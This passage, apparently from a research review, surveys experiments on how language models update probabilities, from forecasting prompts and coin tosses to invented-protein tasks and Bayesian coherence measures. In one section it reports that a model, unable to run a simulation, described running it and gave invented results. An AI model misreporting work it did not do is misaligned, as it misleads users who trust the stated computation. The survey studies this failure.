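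These models had to choose a side instead of giving a probability. A fall from 80% to 60% would leave the choice unchanged, while a fall from 51% to 49% would reverse it. The zero for Qwen3.8-27B therefore doesn't prove that the track records had no effect on its estimate. But a model that can clearly identify the more reliable source may still use that information less than another model does.

### Asking for five estimates

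To reduce extreme answers, Jhang also asked models for five probabilities at once, each with a weight for how likely that estimate was, and took the weighted average. Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations. But the average movement shrank in 14 of them, including by 43% for Qwen3-8B and 68% for OLMo-2-7B. It shrank much less for the larger commercial models.

Changes in individual answers suggest that the smaller movements are not closer to correct. After a supporting sentence, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that didn't change fell from 23% to 5%, but the share that moved the wrong way rose from 14% to 34%. Across both kinds of sentence, 66% of its answers moved the right way under either method.

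Averaging also pulls widely spread estimates towards the middle. In one item, a woman is using a computer, and the added sentence places her at a counter in an Apple store, which makes it likely the computer is a demonstration model. Gemma 4 26B's most heavily weighted estimate fell from 75% to 15%. The weighted average fell only from 50% to 33%, and the unweighted average rose from 20% to 37%.

In a later, unplanned analysis, Jhang found that the estimate with the most weight preserved more movement than the weighted average in 14 of 15 configurations. For gpt-oss-120b, the estimate with the most weight gave 1.7 points more movement than asking for one number, while the weighted average gave 2.3 points less.

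Jhang tried a simpler change that also looks promising, asking two older OpenAI models to write two to four sentences of reasoning before giving one estimate. The changes in the models' probabilities then better distinguished supporting sentences from opposing ones, with AUROC rising from 0.906 to 0.919 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.863 to 0.920 for GPT-4.1-mini. The test used only 30 items, so this is weak evidence.

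### Removing one news article

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested how forecasts change when evidence is removed. The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast. It answered 354 questions about future events with news articles in the prompt, then answered them again with each article removed in turn. The researchers averaged three answers per prompt and reran the original prompts as a control.

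Removing an article changed the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the written reasoning changed no more than it does when the same prompt is run twice. Sarfati and colleagues think the article influenced the forecast in these 107 cases without the reasoning showing it.

Chance could account for many of these changes. If single answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of three answers has a standard deviation of 4.1. About 22% of removals would then change the estimate by more than 5 points even if no article mattered, while 35% actually did. Repeated answers in Jhang's test of the original Qwen3-8B had a standard deviation of roughly 8.5 points, which would raise the share expected by chance to 47%. A change caused by chance would also leave the reasoning mostly the same. In 79% of the 107 cases,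 the output of a probe on the model's activations shifted in the same direction as the stated number, but random differences between runs could move both.

The probability also refers to whatever answer the model gives to an open question, such as who will win an award. If removing an article changes the answer, the two probabilities are for different claims. Fixing the hypothesis in advance, as Zeng and Zhang and Jhang did, avoids this problem.

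### How many answers a small shift needs

A standard formula gives the number of answers needed for each version of the prompt:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of single answers and δ is the true shift. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning the experiment would detect a real shift four times out of five.

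Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 justifies raising a 90% estimate by 1.5 points. If the answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting that shift requires about 174 answers with the evidence and 174 without it. With only 90 of each, the shift would be about twice its standard error, and an experiment would miss it about half the time.

Noise varies a lot between models. When Jhang asked the same questions twice, the two answers differed by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9.6 for Qwen3-8B. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, dividing these averages by 1.13 gives the standard deviation of a single answer. These estimates are rough because they come from only 20 items.

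| Standard deviation of single answers | Answers per version, from 50% (shift of 4.5 points) | Answers per version, from 90% (shift of 1.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 3 | 28 |
| 5.0 | 19 | 174 |
| 6.8 (OLMo-2-7B) | 36 | 323 |
| 8.5 (Qwen3-8B) | 56 | 504 |

Comparing evidence in opposite directions requires far fewer answers. From 90%, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 against the hypothesis should lower the estimate by 1.8 points, so the versions with evidence for and against the hypothesis should differ by 3.3 points. The required number of answers is inversely proportional to the square of this difference. With a standard deviation of 5 points, 36 answers to each version are enough.

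Repeating a question helps reveal a small change in a model's estimate only if its answers vary. A model that always rounds to the nearest multiple of five will answer 90% whether its estimate is 90% or 91.5%, however many times it is asked. If its answers vary, the same change could appear as the model answering 95% instead of 90% three more times in ten. Rounding is therefore the biggest problem for models with consistent answers, which would otherwise need the fewest repetitions. It matters less near the middle of the scale, where the same evidence should raise an estimate from 50% to about 54.5%, which rounds to 55%.

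The rounding that Dai and Wang found in models' confidence probably affects other probabilities too, but researchers who can read token probabilities may be able to avoid it. In the visual tests by Kumaran and colleagues, the average gap between Qwen 2.5 7B's scores for the two possible answers changed almost linearly with the strength of the evidence. This suggests that, at least in simple choices, a model can respond internally to differences too small to change the number it writes.

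### The range still untested

The smallest average response in the main results of either Zeng and Zhang or Jhang was 11.7 percentage points. An update that large implies a likelihood ratio of at least 1.6, whatever the starting probability. Some of Jhang's sentences are surely weaker evidence than that, but nobody has measured which ones. Zeng and Zhang's "subtle" changes may also justify only much smaller updates than the model made.

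The experiments therefore leave a large gap in testing for evidence with a known likelihood ratio between 1 and about 1.6. Such evidence should move an estimate of 50% by less than 12 points, one of 90% by less than 4 points and one of 99% by less than half a point. Many single laboratory results, opinion polls and news reports are probably about this weak. Testing this range properly requires problems in which the experimenter sets the likelihood ratio, with enough repetitions to distinguish a shift of one or two points from noise.

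## Do models update correctly when the right answer can be computed?

Coin tosses are the simplest problem of this kind. The experimenter decides how the coin behaves and which tosses the model sees, so Bayes' rule gives an exact answer for every prompt. These tests therefore avoid the main weakness of the experiments on patients and photo captions, where nobody knew how large the updates should have been. However, we can't infer much about a model's knowledge of biology or politics from its skill with coins.

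### The same probability, different updates

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and a forecaster starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). For any given θ, a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses has a probability of θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). The forecaster weights each possible θ by this quantity. The chance of heads on the next toss is then the weighted average of θ, which an integral over all values from 0 to 1 gives as

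∫ θ × θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dθ / ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dθ = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the real tosses. One head in two tosses gives 2/4 and 20 heads in 40 tosses gives 21/42, so the estimate is 50% in both cases. But one more head has very different effects:

| Heads so far | Estimate | Estimate after one more head | Change in points |
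|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 60.0% | +10.0 |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 53.8% | +3.8 |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 51.2% | +1.2 |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 50.5% | +0.5 |

In general, after k heads in n tosses, one more head closes 1/(n + 3) of the gap between the current estimate and 100%. It multiplies the odds that the next toss will be heads by (k + 2)/(k + 1), which is 1.5 after one head in two tosses and 1.05 after 20 in 40. Two forecasters who both say 50% may therefore need to update by different amounts after the same toss, if they have seen different numbers of tosses. Both of these ratios are in the weak range that the experiments by Zeng and Zhang and by Jhang left largely untested.

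People often neglect the amount of evidence too. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes an urn of red and white balls in which two thirds are one color and one third are the other. One person draws four red balls and one white. Another draws 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so the first person's odds should be 2³, or 8 to 1, and the second person's 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Most people find the smaller sample more convincing because a larger share of it is red.

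### Learning from tosses

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models that are now about two years old or more. They measured the probabilities the models gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next token after text such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". With no earlier tosses in the prompt, every model favored heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt didn't help much. Models without chat training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias, and chat versions did only slightly better.

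Showing models actual tosses worked better. Three tosses made a clear difference with Llama 3.1 8B, though its probabilities did not fully match the coin's even after 100. Gupta and colleagues also showed models a sequence of 100 tosses in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted the results with a version of Bayes' rule that multiplies the counts of earlier heads and tails by a forgetting factor, γ, before adding each new toss. A γ of 1 gives the ordinary rule, and lower values give older tosses less weight. The best-fitting values for eight models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

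Gupta and colleagues conclude that models broadly follow Bayes' rule once they see evidence, and that most of their errors come from bad priors, which seems too generous. With a forgetting factor of γ, the weights of all past tosses add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so even a model at 0.91 never uses more than about 11 tosses' worth of evidence. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head should raise the estimate from 50% to about 50.5%. A model at 0.91 would go from 50% to about 54.5%, and a model at 0.31 would go to about 85%. Some forgetting is sensible if the coin might have changed, as this one had, but not that much.

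*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used coins with a fixed bias and found less agreement with Bayes' rule. It showed 100 tosses, one at a time, to seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, and larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

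The wording of the prompt may explain some of the overshooting. The model had to predict the next toss, and its estimate was the probability it gave to the token "heads". If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is always heads, so chat training could push this token probability towards 100% even in a model that would state 75% if asked for the chance of heads.

### How many tosses is an estimate worth?

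In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much new evidence it takes to shift a model's estimate. They call this the weight of a belief and express it in tosses. It differs from Good's weight of evidence, which describes the evidence rather than the belief.

In their main comparison, the model gets old evidence in one of two forms. A record lists every toss in order, and a summary gives only the totals, such as 21 heads and 43 tails in 64 observations. The order is irrelevant for a coin with a fixed bias, so the two forms should have the same effect. The researchers then add 16 new tosses, of which either 25% or 75% are heads, and ask for an estimate. After repeating this with different shares of heads in the old evidence, they fit the equation

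estimate = c + a × (share of heads in old tosses) + S × (share of heads in new tosses)

and calculate the weight as 16 × a / S. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, Bayes' rule gives a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so the weight is 64, the true number of old tosses. A model with a = 0.6 and S = 0.4 relies more on the new tosses, and its weight is only 24. Squeezing every estimate towards 50% would shrink a and S equally and leave the weight unchanged.

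Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. They asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss. Every weight in this table should be 64:

| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
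| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models consistently gave records too little weight, equivalent to between 20 and 53 tosses, so new tosses moved their estimates too far. They gave summaries a weight of anywhere from 9 to 151 tosses. Suppose a model has seen 32 heads in 64 tosses and then sees 12 heads in 16. The correct estimate is 54.9%. Using Bayes' rule but counting the first 64 tosses as 20 gives 60.5%. Counting them as 9 gives about 65%, and counting them as 151 gives 52.4%.

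Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. This is weaker evidence about scale than the range of sizes suggests, because the three largest models use only 10 to 22 billion of their parameters per token, fewer than Qwen3-32B uses.

Some of the weights also average very different answers. After Qwen3-235B read a summary and 16 new tosses, 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses repeated the old proportion without adjusting for the new tosses. Its weight of 100 averages those answers with others that did use the new evidence.

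### When a summary replaces the record

Li and colleagues ran a second test that needs no fitted equation. They took records and summaries for which a model's estimates of the next toss agreed within two points, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own computers, the estimate responded 1.6 to 2.2 times as much to the new tosses after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it responded 2.5 times as much after a record as after a summary. Only in Qwen3-32B did it respond about equally in both cases, and only when the question was about the next toss.

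This matters for software that shortens long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary. A developer could check that the model gives the same answer before and after the replacement, but the model could still react differently to the next piece of evidence. No single correction would fix this, because the error goes in both directions.

When the prompt gave sixteen new tosses as totals, the estimates moved about twice as far as when it listed the tosses one by one.

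Li and colleagues suggest that these models work out a new estimate from the text each time instead of keeping a running count of the evidence. In one test, they blocked Llama 3.1 8B from accessing the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record when it predicted the next toss. The model had processed the last 16 tosses while the first 48 were still accessible, so it could have stored a running count. But the weight of the record fell from about 14 tosses to 4.

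They also altered the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models so that the models predicted the next toss as if they had read a different record. Sixteen new tosses removed at least three quarters of this change, but less than 60% of the effect of a real record. A passage about a library left the change in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the change lasted at least as well as the effect of a real record. That model has a different design, in which most layers carry a compressed state forward instead of drawing directly on earlier text, so the explanation may not apply to every kind of model.

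### Writing out the counts

The errors mostly disappeared when the models could reason before answering. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B with the next-toss question. When the models answered directly, they gave 64 tosses the weight that 17 to 30 tosses should get if they saw a record, and 16 to 107 if they saw a summary. With reasoning, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form, and 16 tosses the weight of 15 or 16.

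In their written reasoning, the models stated the old totals, added the new tosses, and calculated one proportion from the sum, which automatically gives the old evidence the right weight. The most common remaining problem was miscounting. After a 64-toss record, only 64% to 79% of the answers matched the proportion in the true totals, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B's written count implied a different answer from the true count, and its answer matched the written count in 179 of them. But the miscounts were often harmless. In one example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%.

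Models use many tokens to reason through a calculation that a program could do almost instantly. With a 64-toss record and 16 new tosses, the median response took between 1,926 and 11,149 tokens, depending on the model.

Some leading commercial models need less help. Li and colleagues tested three of them with a slightly different prompt, so the results aren't directly comparable with the table. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64 in both records and summaries, though it still reasoned on 5% of the prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, also with reasoning off, gave records a weight of 67 to 72 but summaries only 39 to 49. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight of 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off. So the open models' failure isn't a general limit on language models, although outsiders can't see what computation a commercial model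 does before it replies.

### Inferring the cause and predicting the result

A coin's bias is also the probability that its next toss lands heads, so estimating one gives the other. In many problems, inference and prediction are separate steps, and a model can do one better than the other. Samanta and colleagues tested this with movie ratings. The model received descriptions of four types of user, including each type's average rating for every movie, and then 50 ratings from a new user. It had to infer the user's type and predict their rating of another movie. The movies had no titles or genres, so knowledge of films couldn't help.

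The researchers measured how far each set of probabilities was from the correct one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). The largest Llama model inferred user types better than the smallest, with a distance of 45 rather than 61, but it was further off on ratings, at 53 rather than 28. Qwen 2.5 32B was also among the better models on types, at 47, but the worst on ratings, at 66.

Some gap was inevitable, because the correct answer was calculated from the full distribution of each type's ratings and the models saw only averages. But all the models faced that handicap, so it doesn't explain why larger ones did worse on ratings. The larger models may have put too much probability on a single rating, as they did on one side of the coin. Samanta and colleagues also told each model which user type it had found most likely, which modestly improved some models' rating predictions.

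Results were worse in a poker study of one model. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 sets of probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B about hidden hands in two-player games. They compared these with one calculation based on the cards alone and another that also used the opponent's actions. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06.

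Ilanyan and Jain describe the updates as nearly fixed in size. Such a model will seem to overreact if most of the evidence is weak and to underreact if most of it is strong, so the "three to six times" figure probably depends on the mix of situations in the game. The reference answer also depends on assumptions about how the opponent plays, since a raise is weaker evidence of a good hand if the opponent often bluffs. Those assumptions are less likely to explain the error about trash hands, which seems to come mainly from not accounting for how common bad hands are.

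### Invented proteins

Problems about coins require little more than counting. Filbry and colleagues, whose tests of contradictory forecasts used some of the same models, built a harder problem called ProteinWorld. Each of its worlds contains eight proteins with invented names and eight measurable attributes. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein and the exact distribution of every attribute. The model then chooses experiments, sees the results, and states the probability of each protein. The researchers generated each world at random, so a model can't have learned the answer from its training data.

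In the simple version, an experiment reveals an attribute exactly, and the attribute follows a bell curve whose mean and variance depend on the protein. The likelihood of a result for each protein is the height of that protein's curve at the observed value. In one example with four equally likely proteins, the result practically ruled out two and favored a third, Xylocorein, over the fourth by a likelihood ratio of 29. Xylocorein's probability should have been 96.7%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3%, which implies a ratio of only 1.8. With reasoning, it wrote out the formula for each curve and got 96.7%.

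The full test gave similar results. Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tried drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. The stronger models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than chance. By the end, every model's probability for the true protein was, on average, at least 30 points lower than the probability from a program that used Bayes' rule both to update and to choose its experiments. With reasoning, the three models that support it were almost exactly right however many experiments they had seen. Their few errors came from arithmetic slips or running out of tokens, and they often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct answer.

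### Simulations that never ran

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes affect one another and the experiments give noisy readings. Calculating a likelihood then requires an integral with no exact formula. The standard solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random examples of each protein and averages how well they fit the result. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are its probabilities in an example with four equally likely proteins and two experimental results:

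| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

With reasoning only, Gemini set up the problem correctly and recognized that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it described doing so and reported invented results. A user who saw only the explanation would have had good reason to trust the numbers. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and approximated the answer instead.

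When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it also approximated the answer. It used each protein's average attributes, ignored how much they vary, and gave a probability of zero to two proteins whose correct combined probability was 42%. This error is especially bad when more evidence is coming, because under Bayes' rule no later result can raise a probability of zero.

Given access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct simulation that drew a million samples per protein. In the example, its answers were within 1.4 points of the correct ones, a gap that random sampling can explain. Across the full set of tests, it performed as well as the exact program. It was the only model in this part of the study, but it is well behind the current best models, so newer ones can probably do this too.

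### When nobody supplies the likelihoods

Reasoning and code correct errors in the calculation. In ProteinWorld, the prompt gives the probability of each result for each protein, and in the coin problems the coin's bias determines the probability of each result. With a real laboratory result or news report, the model has to judge the likelihood ratio itself, and a wrong ratio gives a wrong estimate even if the arithmetic is correct. If a result has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 but the model takes it to be 2 and applies Bayes' rule correctly, its estimate will move from 50% to 66.7% instead of 54.5%.

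In one coin experiment, three models tended to use different methods when the prompt left out information needed for the answer. Li and colleagues told models that a source had given a probability of heads and that 95% or 55% of its past reports were accurate, then showed them 16 tosses. The correct answer depends on what an inaccurate report means, which the prompt didn't specify. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B was about equally likely to ignore the source or to combine its figure with the tosses, weighting it by the source's past accuracy. The three models had nearly always used the same method when they had only tosses to count.

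Filbry and colleagues also tested models on Twenty Questions, where the model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The model had to estimate the likelihoods itself, such as how probable a "yes" to "Does it swim?" would be for each animal, and the researchers checked whether its final probabilities followed from those estimates. Reasoning made all three models that supported it more consistent, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The test doesn't check the estimates themselves, so a model could pass it while being wrong about which animals swim.

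## Are updates consistent with the model's own other estimates?

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior outside coin tosses and invented proteins, but researchers can still check whether a model's update fits its other estimates. They ask the model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and for its posterior. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior from the first three numbers and compare it with the one the model stated. *BASIL* uses this method, for example.

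Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a company will miss its sales target. It also estimates a 6% chance that the finance chief will resign this month if the company is going to miss the target, and a 2% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so news of a resignation should raise the model's estimate of a miss to 66.7%. If its new estimate is 75% instead, at least one of the four estimates must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

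A model can pass the consistency test even if its likelihoods are wrong, as with Twenty Questions. It can also fail while accurately reporting what it believes. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision maker can truly hold inconsistent beliefs.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, ran this test on base models, which have gone through pretraining but not chat training. They read the estimates from token probabilities and compared two hypotheses at a time. In the example they use to explain their data, the hypotheses are ways to finish the sentence "My favourite author is", and the evidence is a way to finish "I prefer reading". Here are some invented probabilities for one pair:

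| Probability of | Jane Austen | Charles Dickens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's name, before the evidence | 2% | 3% | 0.67 |
| The author's name, after "subtle irony" | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| The words "subtle irony", given the author | 0.08% | 0.02% | 4 |

The ratio of the two authors' probabilities rises from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25, so the observed update is 3.5 decibans. The ratio of the model's own likelihoods is 4, so the expected update is 6.0 decibans. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between observed and expected updates over many such cases. Imran and colleagues used 6,460 cases, which combined pairs of hypotheses from ten categories with different pieces of evidence and earlier conversations.

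A correlation ignores scale, so a model whose updates were always half the expected size would still have a perfect BCC of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line that best predicts observed updates from expected ones, which should be 1. They rejected average squared error as a main measure because it favors uninformative models. A model that gave every token the same probability, for example, would have no error because its expected and observed updates would all be zero.

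The table compares a small and a large model from each of five families:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |
| GPT-2 | 0.1 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
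| Pythia | 0.2 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |

Across all the models tested, the BCC correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906). It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. The trend may not continue in today's much larger models, which also have chat training and usually reason before they answer.

### Why the slopes are so low

The highest slope in the table, 0.48, means that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 typically changes the odds by a factor of only about 2. Every model appears to underreact strongly to evidence, judged by its own other estimates, though the measurement method probably explains much of this.

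The likelihood in this test is the probability of an exact string of words. "Subtle irony" and "quiet irony" are nearly the same evidence, but a model may give them quite different likelihood ratios because of how people tend to write about each author. This adds noise to the expected updates, which are on the horizontal axis, and noise there flattens a fitted line even if the true slope is 1. Longer evidence can add more noise because it has more words. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes for less probable evidence, which would usually include the longer texts, and they suspect this is connected to the underreaction.

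The published figures put a rough limit on this effect. If all the scatter came from independent noise in the expected updates, the true slope would be the fitted slope divided by the square of the BCC. For the larger model in each family, the true slope would then be between 0.74 and 0.93. So noise could explain most of the apparent underreaction, but perhaps not all of it.

Imran and colleagues also acknowledge that these token probabilities may be a poor proxy for any belief that would guide a model's actions, because a 2% chance that the next words are "Jane Austen" is a prediction about a text.

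### Coherence over a long game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the BCC to chat models playing games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model plays many rounds against an opponent who chooses between actions A and B. The opponent is one of two types, each with its own fixed probability of playing A. The likelihoods come from the rules of the game instead of from the model, so this version of the BCC tests the model's updates against an outside standard.

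They measured the model's estimate of the opponent's type by asking for it and by training a probe on the model's activations. Early in the game, the probe's estimates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but both got worse as the game went on. The BCC of the probe's estimates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in a poker game and a game about finding a secret impostor. For Llama 3.1 70B in the simplest game, the slope started near 1 and then dropped below it, so later actions moved the probe's estimate too little.

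If one type plays A 70% of the time and the other 30%, each A is equally strong evidence in every round and should multiply the odds of the first type by 2.33. A model that used only the share of As would update less in later rounds, because one more A raises the share from 60% to 67% after five rounds but only from 60% to 62% after twenty. This explanation would fit Sobotka and colleagues' results, though they don't test it. People neglect sample size in the same way in urn experiments.

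Rounding may also contribute to the decline in stated estimates. After several informative rounds, the correct probability is often above 98%, where a model that answers in whole percentages can barely express an update.

### The information processing gap

The BCC describes a whole set of updates. A different measure applies to each update separately. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, use what they call the information processing gap, which draws on a 1988 argument by the economist Arnold Zellner. Zellner treated any way of updating as a machine that takes in a prior and a likelihood and puts out a posterior, and then compared the information on the two sides. If q(h) is the posterior that the forecaster states for hypothesis h, the difference is

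gap = Σ q(h) ln q(h) + ln P(E) − Σ q(h) ln [prior(h) × P(E | h)].

Here P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum of prior(h) × P(E | h) over all the hypotheses. Bayes' rule says that the correct posterior b(h) is prior(h) × P(E | h) / P(E), so the formula simplifies to

gap = Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / b(h)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the stated posterior equals the Bayesian one and positive otherwise. In the sales example, the model's own estimates imply a posterior of 66.7%. The divergence is 0.016 if the model states 75%, and 0.24 if it states 95%. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's team measured the divergence over four fixed hypotheses, using priors and likelihoods from the model.

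A posterior that "loses information" in Zellner's sense may still be closer to the truth, so the phrase can mislead. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains that, in the general theory, the loss concerns coherence with the prior and likelihood, and that different measures of information can favor different rules.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the tasks than exact Bayesian calculation with the model's own probability estimates. The researchers conclude that applying Bayes' rule doesn't help because the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

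### How exact arithmetic can make a forecast worse

Suppose a model estimates that a laboratory result appears in 50% of cases where a hypothesis is true and 10% of cases where it is false, a likelihood ratio of 5. The real figures are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 1.5. The model starts with a 50% probability for the hypothesis and is given three independent results of this kind. If it multiplies its own ratios, it reaches odds of 125 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis.

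A second model has the same wrong likelihoods but cuts every update to 40% of its proper size in log-odds. By the standard of its own estimates, it is badly incoherent. These are the two models' forecasts and expected Brier scores, along with their scores if the ratio of 5 had been right:

| Method | Forecast | Brier score if the real ratio is 1.5 | Brier score if the real ratio is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
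| Bayes' rule with the model's likelihoods | 99.2% | 0.225 | 0.008 |
| Updates cut to 40% | 87.3% | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Bayes' rule with the real likelihoods | 77.1% or 99.2% | 0.176 | 0.008 |

The incoherent model forecasts better than a coherent one when the likelihoods are too extreme, and worse when they are right. It also forecasts better when the likelihoods are individually correct but are wrongly treated as independent, as with five news reports that all repeat one source. A model that has learned to update less on similar pieces of evidence may forecast well even if it can't state likelihoods that would justify the smaller updates.

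By contrast, Filbry and colleagues found that exact updating helped a lot in Twenty Questions. As in ProteinWorld, models that answered without reasoning finished at least 30 points behind a program that used Bayes' rule, but here the program took its likelihoods from the same models. Part of the program's advantage came from choosing better questions. The two findings on exact updating are compatible, because a model is much more likely to be right about whether penguins swim than about how often a finance chief resigns.

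A model can also disregard a good prior when it states a posterior directly. In a diagnostic example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model had a strong prior in favor of a hypothesis and then saw experimental evidence. It gave a posterior of 0.51, as though it had no prior, while formally combining the prior and the evidence gave 0.74. This is one reason some systems calculate the posterior outside the model.

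Incoherence is therefore a poor predictor of bad forecasts unless one knows how good the likelihoods are. It is more useful as a warning that the model's estimates can't all be used together. Combining a model's likelihoods with one's own prior may give a much worse answer than asking the model for a posterior.

### A likelihood of zero

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the numbers in a problem about stereotypes. In the problem, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then estimates it again after being told that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) recently performed surgery. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and nurses of that sex perform surgery. Each model answered 420 times.

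The models' posteriors were close to what Bayes' rule gives, as people's were in an earlier study. But this is a weak test of whether the models use base rates, because in at least 99% of trials their estimate of the share of nurses who perform surgery was exactly 0%. Given that estimate, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, so the correct posterior is 100% whatever the prior was.

Even so, the answers depended on the order of the questions. When Claude gave the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%. When it gave them last, its median posterior was 95%. Although 95% is only 5 points lower, the information processing gap would be infinite, because 95% leaves a 5% chance for something the model's own likelihoods make impossible. The 0% likelihood is probably a worse estimate than the 95% posterior, since a likelihood of 0.5% could have justified that posterior.

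In a second task, the models judged the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had reasoned from base rates, as the models had. They condemned this person more strongly than the human participants in the earlier study did. Vitali and Banaji call this "Bayesian hypocrisy". The models' answers are inconsistent with how they judge others, but this doesn't violate any rule of probability. Someone can believe a statistical claim about men and women and also think that a person who voices it is behaving badly. Both models are also well behind current ones.

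### When the starting estimate predicts the update

The next test doesn't need any likelihoods, only the rule that a forecaster's possible posteriors should average out to its prior. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He and colleagues turned the condition into a regression over many questions:

update = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error.

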